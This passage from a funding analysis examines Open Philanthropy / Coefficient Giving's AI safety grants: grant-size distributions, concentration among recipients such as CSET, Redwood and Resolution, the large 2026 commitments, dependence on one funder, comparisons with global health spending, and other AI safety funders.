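| Largest 10% (20 grants) | $3.1 million | 74% |
| Largest 50% (100 grants) | $257,000 | 97% |

The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all grants are equal) to 1 (one grant accounts for all the money), would be about 0.83. It would be the same if one-sixth of the grants were equal in size and the rest were zero.

### Does the model fit the real grants?

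The two largest grants to CSET, $55 million and about $39 million, make up 28% of McAleese's total if both are in his data. They very probably are, because the annual totals for 2015 to 2023 include both grants and add up to almost the same sum as his total.

The model's 35% for the top two grants is higher than the real figure, but it applies to an unlimited number of grants, including very rare ones far above $55 million. A typical set of only 200 would contain none of those, and its two largest grants would be about $48 million and $26 million, or 22% of $336 million. The real figure lies between 22% and 35%, which is consistent with the model, though this is not a very demanding test.

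A better test uses all 47 grants with the AI label in the 2022 public record. Their median was $309,441 and their mean was $1.54 million, which gives a σ of 1.79. The table compares the model's predictions for that σ with the public record.

| 2022 AI grants | Model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five largest | 71% | 67% |
| Share of the smallest 23 | 3% | 4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.79 | 0.76 |

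The model slightly overstates the inequality but is otherwise close. The 23 smallest grants of 2022 made up half of Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year by number but almost none of their total value. Together they came to $2.7 million, about a quarter of what Redwood Research received in one grant that year.

Grant sizes can look much more equal over shorter periods. One Open Philanthropy list, from about early 2025, has 24 entries with amounts, and their mean is only twice their median. The largest is $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. A list covering a few weeks will usually miss the rare large grants, so its mean tends to be too low. The median is much less affected.

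### Repeat grants to the same recipient

Grant sizes alone understate how much of the money goes to a few organisations, because many of them receive several grants. CSET received three, worth a combined $102 million. The largest was 16% of McAleese's total, and the three together were 30%.

| Share of the $336 million | By grant | By recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 16% | 30% |
| Five largest | 44% | 50% |
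| Ten largest | 55% | 60% |

These shares are based on large grants with published amounts, from the first grant in 2015 to the end of 2023. The table leaves out the $14.5 million entry for alignment projects because several recipients shared that money. The top-five and top-ten shares are minimums, because adding any missing large grant would raise them.

After CSET, the largest recipients on this count are OpenAI, MIT, CHAI and Redwood, followed by the Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI, RAND, the National Science Foundation and the Center for a New American Security. CSET accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. The difference is largest in the first row and shrinks further down because few of the other large recipients had more than one big grant.

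Within a single year, combining grants to the same recipient changes concentration little. The five largest grants of 2022 went to different recipients, so the top five's share is 67% whether counted by grant or by recipient. The top ten's share rises from 82% to 85% when counted by recipient, mostly because the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university research groups, received seven grants worth $4.6 million in total, the largest about $2 million.

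That example also shows why it is hard to define a "recipient". Some of the initiative's grants paid for a mentoring programme and others for joint work with CHAI, so the organisation that received the money wasn't always the one most people would say had been funded. A university can also contain several unrelated recipients. Counting the University of California, Berkeley as one would combine CHAI with laboratories that have little to do with each other. The figures above count CHAI and CSET separately from their universities because each had its own leaders and its own plans for the money.

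### More grants or larger grants?

The public record for 2025 lists about $400 million in 226 grants, an average of $1.8 million. That is close to McAleese's average of $1.67 million for the earlier years, which suggests that spending grew mainly because the funder made more grants.

| Period | Grants per year | Average grant ($ million) | Total per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 15 | 2.0 | 31 |
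| 2022 | 47 | 1.5 | 72 |
| 2023 | about 47 | about 1.0 | 46 |
| 2025 | 226 | 1.8 | 400 |

The number for 2023 is rough because it comes from subtracting the earlier grants from McAleese's total of 200. The five large grants that produced the spending peaks in 2015 to 2021 account for most of the average for that period. Without them, the average falls to about $0.7 million.

Between 2022 and 2025, the total grew 5.5-fold, while the number of grants grew 4.8-fold and their average size grew 15%. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of number and size add up to the total growth, the number of grants accounts for 92% of it.

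But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2025 count includes the fund for GCR work outside the AI programme and the 2022 count doesn't. Including such grants can change the figures substantially. A mid-2025 copy of the Good Ventures database begins with 13 AI-labelled grants from June of that year, worth $29.2 million. The same page has three grants for AI safety training and careers under the broader GCR label, worth $26.8 million, of which $25.6 million is a single grant to BlueDot Impact. Adding the three nearly doubles the total and raises the average from $2.2 million to $3.5 million.

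Adding the capacity-building programme to the 2022 figures makes their scope closer to that of the 2025 figures. The 2022 total is then 91 grants worth $145 million, an average of $1.6 million each. By 2025, the number of grants had grown 2.5-fold and their average size had grown 11%. The number of grants still accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in total value, although that growth is only half as large as it was without the programme in the 2022 figures.

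The 2025 count also seems to group or omit many small technical grants, which probably strengthens the result. If the same $400 million had been split among 326 grants, for example, the average would have been $1.2 million, lower than in 2022. Unpublished grants could raise the average, but only if they were unusually large.

The typical grant was probably noticeably larger in 2025 than in 2022, although the average was stable. The early 2025 list and the 13 AI-labelled grants from June contain 37 entries in total. Their average is $1.54 million, the same as in 2022, but their median is about $500,000, up from $309,000. Some of that increase is inflation, and 37 entries are a small sample.

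### The very large grants of 2026

Resolution announced its $160 million grant in July 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) estimated that this was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit. The grant was also nearly half of McAleese's total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

Resolution, first called Sequent, was only about a month old. Geoffrey Irving leads it, and it aims to do alignment research rigorous enough to give high confidence that a system is safe, or else to show why that confidence is hard to get. Much of the plan depends on AI systems doing part of the theoretical work.

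Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving reports the grant as the full $160 million, so its 2026 commitments probably include the conditional part. If Resolution never met the conditions, about 5% of the total in a year with $1 billion in commitments would never be paid out.

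The base also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on outside alignment research and on shared services it depends on. Some of the $160 million will therefore reach other organisations, whose names won't appear next to that amount in the funder's record.

Redwood received $10.7 million in August 2022 and $36 million in November 2025. By September 2026, the funder's staff had recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. If that sum doesn't include any of the earlier money, the three amounts add up to over $116 million, which is more than CSET received in total.

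If grant sizes still followed the old pattern, about one in 500 would be for $68 million or more, according to the lognormal model fitted to McAleese's figures. The funder approved or recommended at least three grants of that size or more in the first nine months of 2026: the grants to Resolution and Redwood, and the Epoch AI renewal.

Coefficient Giving made most of its GCR grants above $20 million in 2026, so it almost certainly made others that year besides the three that are known. It had made at least six in earlier years, two to CSET and one each to OpenAI, BlueDot, FAR.AI and Redwood, so a majority means at least seven in 2026. Four more grants of just over $20 million each would bring the total for the seven to over $378 million, though some of the four could be for biosecurity.

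The timing also suggests that the funder made large grants it hasn't named. Resolution announced its grant in early July, so it probably isn't part of the $352 million that the funder committed in August. Even if the Redwood and Epoch grants were both committed in August, about $214 million of that month's total went to other recipients.

Growth in 2026 therefore has a different source from growth in 2025. If the average grant had stayed at $1.8 million, committing $1 billion would have taken about 565 grants, two and a half times the 2025 number. If instead seven grants entirely for AI total $378 million and the rest average $1.8 million, the year would have about 360 grants averaging $2.8 million, and the number and size of grants would contribute equally to the growth. Size probably contributes more than this, because $378 million is the minimum total for seven such grants.

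Concentration has changed direction too.

| Year | Largest known grant, share of the year | Three largest known grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20% | 53% |
| 2023 | 15% | 38% |
| 2025 | 9% | 23% |
| 2026 (projected) | 16% | 30% |

The 2022 figures cover grants under the AI label, while the 2025 figures cover the wider public record. Part of the fall up to 2025 occurred simply because three grants are a smaller fraction of 226 than of 47. The rise in 2026 is more striking because the funder was probably making more grants that year too. An unnamed grant of more than $68 million would raise the 2026 figure further.

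The largest recipients now get far more money than they used to, but a smaller share of the total. In 2019, one grant to CSET made up about 80% of the year's spending, and CSET alone had received 30% of the money up to 2023. Resolution, Redwood, CSET and Epoch have together received about $470 million since 2015, roughly a quarter of the approximately $1.9 billion that the funder will have committed by the end of 2026.

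### Why make grants this large?

Large grants use less staff time per dollar, and staff time is the funder's main constraint. At the technical team's average grant size, committing $160 million would take more than 200 investigations. By contrast, Resolution went from its first conversation with the funder to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

Saving staff time is only worthwhile if the money still does enough good. The last $10 million of a very large grant may achieve less than the first $10 million given to someone else, and an investigator who approves the grant quickly may not find out. But if excellent projects are still as scarce as Favaloro found them before the 2025 expansion, the realistic alternative may be to leave the money unspent for a year or two, and the large grant looks much better by that comparison.

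Some research is also possible only with a large budget. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers in several connected areas, working closely together, and enough computing to run AI models on mathematical problems and do small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs. It will pay well above the norm for non-profits and universities, but won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer their staff. Sixteen groups with $10 million each could do a lot of good work, but they couldn't easily bring together the researchers and computing that Resolution wants.

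Resolution's salaries increase the number of people doing this research if they attract staff from AI companies. If Resolution instead hires from universities or the funder's other grantees, part of the grant moves researchers from one safety organisation to another and raises what everyone has to pay. The conditional $52 million gives the funder some protection against unsuccessful hiring, but the condition doesn't depend on where the hires come from, at least as Resolution describes it.

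Long commitments let recipients plan. A laboratory that knows its income for two or three years can hire people who would not leave a secure job for a one-year contract, and its leaders can spend less time raising money. But the funder must commit money based on what it believes today, so a mistake like its slow response to better AI models becomes more expensive.

The conditions are a sensible compromise because they let Resolution plan for growth without obliging the funder to pay for growth that doesn't happen. But they cover only about a third of the grant, and they concern staff and computing. Nothing in the announcement ties the money to research results. That is understandable for theoretical work, where it may take several years to learn whether an approach was right, but it means the main check on the research will come when Resolution asks for more money.

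### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at the start. A list of several supporters can hide a similar dependence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists several, but nearly all the money probably came from Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in November 2022 and $4.0 million in April 2023. It later ended its support with a $1.87 million "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of running costs. No reason for the decision is given in the grant's entry. A year is a reasonable time for an organisation of that size to find other donors, who would have needed to replace about $2 million.

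Resolution would be in a much harder position. Its base grant alone is 58 times the size of that exit grant, and few other donors to AI safety could cover even a quarter of the base grant. Resolution would probably have to shrink, however good its work was.

After Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work, a person who recommended grants for another fund guessed that many of the affected organisations had access to only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money, and that they faced a funding bar perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a policy change at a single foundation can determine which kinds of work are possible.

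A research group that gets most of its income from one funder also has a reason to choose questions that the funder cares about and to be careful when it disagrees, even if the funder applies no pressure. This would be hard to detect from the outside, because a group that has learned not to challenge its funder's views would publish much the same things as a group that shares them.

Berger answers that without its one funder, an organisation often would not exist. When Smith asked whether AI safety groups such as Redwood would exist without philanthropic money, Berger said that this infrastructure "clearly would not". He added that government institutes set up to do similar work have had trouble keeping their staff. His argument is convincing for a new organisation, which needs someone to fund it first. If Open Philanthropy had refused to fund more than half of any budget, Resolution would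 have had to wait for a second donor who might never have come.

The answer is weaker for organisations that have existed for years. Redwood received its $10.7 million in 2022, and its support has grown roughly sevenfold since. Each increase makes it harder for other donors to provide a meaningful share, so it can deepen the dependence even if everyone involved would prefer more variety. Resolution says it plans to raise more money from a mix of sources once it has shown results. Its success will depend partly on the new donations expected from people at AI companies, some of whom may have their own views about what Resolution should study.

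### Fewer separate bets

Suppose each research grant has a 20% chance of succeeding and a benefit proportional to its size. A single $160 million grant would have an 80% chance of achieving nothing, while the chance that sixteen independent $10 million grants all fail would be under 3%.

The expected benefit is the same in both cases, so a funder that cares only about expected benefit has no reason to prefer the sixteen grants. A foundation can take this view because it can withstand many failed grants. The example favours smaller grants only if the first success matters more than later ones. That could well be true in alignment research, where one method that works might be enough.

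The assumption that benefit is proportional to grant size matters even more. If a group needs four times the money to get twice the results, sixteen grants of $10 million would achieve four times as much as one of $160 million. But if a laboratory needs $100 million before it can produce anything useful, the sixteen small grants would achieve nothing. Most of the disagreement about grants like Resolution's is about which case is closer to the truth, and too few large safety laboratories have long enough records to settle it.

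Independence is also harder to get in practice than in the example. If the same few grantmakers choose all sixteen groups, they are likely to choose people with similar training and ideas about what will work. A single large organisation could in principle be more varied, and Resolution plans a portfolio of research areas. But it has one set of leaders, and a serious mistake in their strategy would affect every team at once.

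Berger told Smith that the funder's early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". That is some evidence that its staff can choose well, but he is judging his own organisation's decisions, and most of those bets were far smaller than the ones it makes now. Redwood had time to show what it could do with $10.7 million before it received $36 million. The funder had much less evidence about Resolution beyond its plans and the people involved.

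Smaller grants also help funders find people who are not yet known. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Not all of them were for AI, but many organisations and researchers got their first funding there. Resolution's grant is more than four times the fund's total giving. The fund is now closing, and EA Funds is starting a new one for small, early projects on transformative AI, with about $1 million so far.

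## AI compared with the funder's other causes and with other AI safety funders

AI received about an eighth of the funder's money in its first decade and about a third in 2025. For 2026 the share is between a third and a half. The range is wide because one promise to global health could count as $1 billion or as less than half of that.

| Period | AI ($ million) | All causes ($ million) | AI's share |
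|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2024 | 336 | about 2,800 | 12% |
| 2024 | 168 | about 670 | 25% |
| 2025 | 351 | over 1,000 | up to 35% |
| 2026 (projected) | over 1,000 | about 2,000 to 2,900 | 35% to 50% |

The first row comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The 2024 total is an estimate of about $670 million, based on Coefficient Giving's report that its giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. Other donors' 15% share would then be about $100 million, which fits with their giving more than doubling to over $200 million in 2025.

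The rise from 12% to 25% is partly due to a change in counting. The 12% figure comes from the public grant record, which leaves out most of the capacity-building programme, while the 25% figure comes from the funder's own accounts. By spring 2024, grants labelled AI or capacity-building came to about $720 million, or 26% of $2.8 billion. Some of that money had nothing to do with AI, so the true share for the first decade was probably between 12% and 26%.

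AI is a bigger part of Tuna and Moskovitz's own giving. If other donors contributed nothing to AI in 2025, the $351 million was about 44% of the roughly $800 million that came from Good Ventures. Forbes India reports a lower total for the couple's giving in fiscal 2025, more than $600 million, perhaps because it counts payments or uses a different year.

Over the funder's whole history, though, global health has received the most money. By the end of 2025 the funder had committed more than $1 billion to health charities on GiveWell's recommendation alone, compared with about $850 million for AI.

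### Why the parts of 2026 exceed the total

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for grants that GiveWell would recommend in 2026. In July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). With more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity, the total for 2026 is at least $2.15 billion, before counting farm animals, housing, economic growth or science. However, Smith reported in September that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion.

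The best explanation is that most of GiveWell's $1 billion hadn't yet gone into any grant. Reid counted $373.4 million in approved grants by 30 November, which left about $627 million with a month left in the year. Using the $373.4 million instead of the $1 billion lowers the total for the three causes to about $1.5 billion and leaves nearly $500 million for everything else.

Coefficient Giving warned in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that practical limits would probably prevent GiveWell from spending even the original $175 million within the year. GiveWell often holds money for a while before directing it. In its 2025 reporting year, which runs from February to January, it raised $616 million and directed $427 million (GiveWell, 2026).

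GiveWell's own forecast also makes it unlikely that the whole $1 billion would go out in 2026. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants for the year, funded by all its donors, to approach or exceed $1 billion. Donors other than Coefficient Giving gave it $307 million in 2024. If they gave about as much in 2026, GiveWell would need only about $700 million from Coefficient Giving to make $1 billion in grants.

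Some large grants may still come late in the year. allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* reports that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, expects up to $214 million from GiveWell for malaria vaccination, with Coefficient Giving's support, if its board agrees in December. It is unclear whether this grant would come from the 2026 money or from the separate malaria budget for later years.

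The difference between commitments and payments could also explain some of the gap. In August Coefficient Giving approved its largest grant, $212 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, and GiveWell added $64 million. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* says the money will pay for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029, so a count of 2026 payments might include little of it. The same is true of later instalments for Redwood and Epoch AI. Smith doesn't define "give away", so his $2 billion could be a total of commitments or of payments.

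The $2 billion total could also be out of date. In December the funder expected the $175 million to be "a little over 10%" of its 2026 giving, which implies a plan of roughly $1.6 billion. The July increase alone would have raised that plan to about $2.4 billion. The $2 billion total therefore makes most sense if it leaves out much of GiveWell's money or dates from before the summer.

Berger's comments to Smith don't settle the question. He said in late August that the funder had so far spent "more than twice as much as last year". Spending had already passed $2 billion if he was comparing eight months of 2026 with all of 2025, but if he meant the same months of each year, $2 billion for the whole of 2026 is plausible.

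The table below shows AI's share under different assumptions, all with $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity. Other causes received roughly $480 million in 2025 if GiveWell's recommendations received about $100 million, the yearly average of an earlier three-year commitment.

| GiveWell money included | AI's share if other causes stay level | AI's share if other causes grow by half |
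|---|---|---|
| The full $1 billion | 38% | 35% |
| $373 million in approved grants | 50% | 45% |

The second row is the better comparison because it counts approved grants, as the AI figure does, rather than a budget. If Gavi's grant goes ahead and counts toward 2026, the shares in that row fall to 45% and 41%. AI's share of the year's money would still be larger than in any earlier year.

### Money for the other causes

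Only AI and biosecurity have published totals for both 2024 and 2025.

| Cause ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (projected) |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 87 | about 100 (assumed) | 1,000 set aside; 373 approved by 30 November |
| Everything else (estimate) | about 385 | about 480 | – |

The last row includes farm animal welfare, housing, economic growth, scientific research and health programmes that GiveWell didn't recommend. Coefficient Giving reported that its farm animal giving was growing significantly in 2026 but didn't state an amount.

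The available figures for several other causes are the sizes of multi-year funds. The Lead Exposure Action Fund raised $104 million to spend over four years, and Open Philanthropy planned to spend at least $30 million over three years on economic growth in poorer countries, according to Berger. The Abundance and Growth Fund, which covers housing and economic growth, began in 2025 with $120 million. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a fund for Strep A vaccines, which had by then raised just over $140 million of a planned $200 million. Coefficient Giving (2026) also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adjust to cuts in health aid, with at least $130 million in grants planned over three years.

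These amounts don't belong in the yearly table, since some of the money comes from other donors and most of it will go out later, but they help show how large AI spending has become. The $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than each of the lead-exposure fund, the Abundance and Growth Fund and the money raised so far for Strep A. If spent evenly, the lead-exposure fund comes to $26 million a year, less than Redwood received in November 2025 alone.

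### Grant sizes

The typical global health grant is much larger than the typical AI grant. The 30 GiveWell-recommended grants that Coefficient Giving had funded by 30 November averaged $12.4 million. AI and related grants in the public record for 2025 averaged $1.8 million.

The August grant for bed nets may account for much of that difference. Coefficient Giving says only part of the grant comes from the 2026 allocation, so it's unclear how much of the $212 million is in Reid's count. If all of it is, the other 29 grants average $5.6 million, still three times the AI average.

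These sizes mostly reflect what the money buys. A charity that already distributes nets can buy millions more at about $3 each. Malaria Consortium, for instance, received $62.6 million for more than 16 million nets in Nigeria. An AI safety group has to find researchers before it can expand. Coefficient Giving similarly finds that, within global health, delivering health programmes is easier to expand than the advocacy and scientific research it also funds.

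The largest AI and global health grants have become closer in size. Resolution's $160 million is about three-quarters of the August grant for nets. The funder is also adding global health start-up grants similar in size to those AI organisations receive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites proposals for new funds, each run by one person responsible for solving a particular problem. It offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea, or $10 million to more than $50 million to begin operating at scale.

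### Did AI take money from other causes?

The 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* reported that a "squeeze" on global health, to support AI and other long-term priorities, seemed to be taking effect that year.

Much of the evidence was a low estimate of GiveWell's 2025 grants, which the chart put at about $195 million. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell itself expected to grant $350 million, and the final figure was $427 million, more than twice the chart's estimate. The maker's corrections removed the apparent decline in total funding and showed GiveWell's funding holding steady, though not growing as fast as effective altruism funding overall.

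The figures for earlier years didn't clearly show a squeeze on global health either. Between 2022 and 2024, money from the funders in the spreadsheet fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term risks, including AI, and 23% for animal welfare. One person replied that global health had still lost more dollars, because it started from a larger base, and that Open Philanthropy was sending far less to GiveWell.

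The maker then did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's own grants. AI had grown compared with the previous five years or so, while biosecurity and the other long-term risks had stayed about level, so the extra AI money probably did not come from them. The breakdown does not show whether that money was new or would otherwise have gone to causes such as global health.

The funder's accounts of its own decisions are better evidence. Open Philanthropy sets a "bar" for the minimum good a global health and wellbeing grant must do. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Raising the bar excludes projects that would previously have received money.

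In 2023 the bar for global health grants rose from about 1,000x to 2,100x, so a grant had to buy a year of healthy life for less than $50. The funder attributed the rise to a fall in its assets, better opportunities it had found, and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". The last reason is the closest it has come to saying officially that other causes gained at global health's expense, but it didn't name those causes or say how much of the rise the shift explains.

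The totals for 2025 support a weaker version of the claim. Money from Good Ventures rose by about $230 million that year, from roughly $570 million to $800 million. Commitments to AI and biosecurity together rose by $218 million. If Good Ventures funded all of those commitments in both years, the rest of its giving rose only 3%, from about $372 million to $384 million.

Nearly all of Good Ventures' additional money went to AI and biosecurity, though its funding for other causes didn't fall, at least before inflation. The growth in other causes came mostly from other donors. This estimate is rough because the funder gives its totals only as "over" $1 billion and "over" $200 million. If other donors provided any of the AI money, more of Good Ventures' increase would have gone to the remaining causes.

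Global health funding also grew very fast in 2026. The allocation for GiveWell rose almost sixfold between December and July, while AI commitments were on course to nearly triple. Approved GiveWell grants alone were more than four times the 2024 total. The funder also reversed its 2023 increase in the bar, lowering it to 1,000x. Coefficient Giving nearly tripled the money available for its effective giving and careers programme, which encourages donations to effective charities and helps people find high-impact jobs.

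The funder can increase its AI and global health spending at the same time partly because different things limit each. AI grants depend on the time of the funder's own staff, while GiveWell does much of the work on global health grants. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. The funder says one reason for giving GiveWell more is that it can move a large sum this way with little extra administration.

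Coefficient Giving also spends more on global health now because of what it expects from AI. If the world handles transformative AI safely, it could become so much richer that fewer people need health aid. In that case, the same money would do more good today than in ten years. The funder calls this a secondary reason. The main one is that it expects donations from Good Ventures and others to grow, and it wants health charities to be ready for that growth too.

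The funder accepts that those donations may never arrive, since they depend on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". If the assets include AI shares, as the expected giving from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests, a crash would reduce funding for AI safety and global health at the same time. The two causes might then have to compete for money again. Even in the good conditions of March 2026, Berger wrote that some budget decisions between funds were still "zero-sum".

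The commitments for the next two years make AI less likely to crowd out global health funding. In July the funder described its $1 billion for GiveWell as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later Reid announced $3.5 billion more: $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. If half the malaria money goes out each year, GiveWell's work will receive $2.5 billion in 2027. AI commitments would have to grow two and a half times again to match that.

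None of this shows what would have happened without the AI programme. Good Ventures might have given global health even more in 2025, or kept the money for later. Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the $1 billion for GiveWell would do more good over ten years if it went to AI, biosecurity or American democracy. One answer is that Moskovitz has enough money left to fund both. That is a fair answer for 2026, when staff time limited AI grants more than money did. It is less convincing for 2023, when the funder's assets had fallen and spending on one cause was more likely to reduce spending on another.

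### Other AI safety funders

The public count of $400 million for AI in 2025 comes from a mid-2026 list of AI safety funders. By that list, the funder supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
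| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 29 | about 63 |
| Total | about 554 | about 1,793 |

Two of the smaller funders have only one figure on the list, which the table uses for both years.

Coefficient Giving is expected to give two and a half times as much as in 2025, and other funders about five times as much. Its share would therefore fall, even though it would give $600 million more. That increase would exceed the other listed funders' combined increases if the estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are slightly too high.

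Those two estimates are the weakest. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, reported $89 million in grants up to the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The list's compiler doubled the six-month difference, which assumes that Longview will grant as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants by the time of the list. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, but that total includes medical research, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $250 million figure is a guess at the AI safety share of that total. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers natural disease outbreaks and the safety of young users, which most AI safety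 funders would leave out.

If Longview gave nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67%, a small fall from 2025. Both will probably give something in the second half of the year, so the share should end up between 56% and 67% if the other estimates are about right.

The list also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which is also on the list, and Moskovitz is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons, a new fund expected to give $20 million. Another listed funder gives some of its money through Manifund, an online grants platform. The effect is small, because BlueDot, Lightcone and Manifund together account for $30 million of the expected 2026 total.

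More importantly, the list leaves out governments, many individual donors and the AI companies' own safety teams. McAleese estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year on such teams, when the largest of the four had perhaps 40 people working on safety. The companies have grown enormously since, so that estimate is too old to use. The funder's 56% is a share of philanthropic money from known organisations, so its share of all AI safety spending must be lower.

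The other funders also make smaller grants, so they are more useful to small projects than their totals suggest. McAleese found a median AI safety grant of $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's median was $257,000. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants totaling $6 million, while Open Philanthropy's public record shows 226 totaling $400 million.

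Most of the people who choose AI safety grants work for Coefficient Giving. It has about 70 staff for this work, according to the list, compared with 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $250 million, each of its two staff will be responsible for $125 million, nearly nine times as much as each person at Coefficient Giving. The foundation will probably have to hire quickly, make very large grants or give money to other organisations to distribute.

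The OpenAI Foundation is the most likely of these funders to rival Coefficient Giving in size. Its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and it has pledged a combined $25 billion for health and AI resilience. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, so it has little record as a grantmaker. Its wealth also depends on the success of OpenAI, a company that safety researchers need to criticise. A laboratory could take the foundation's money to rely less on Coefficient Giving, but it might then find it harder to publish bad news about OpenAI.
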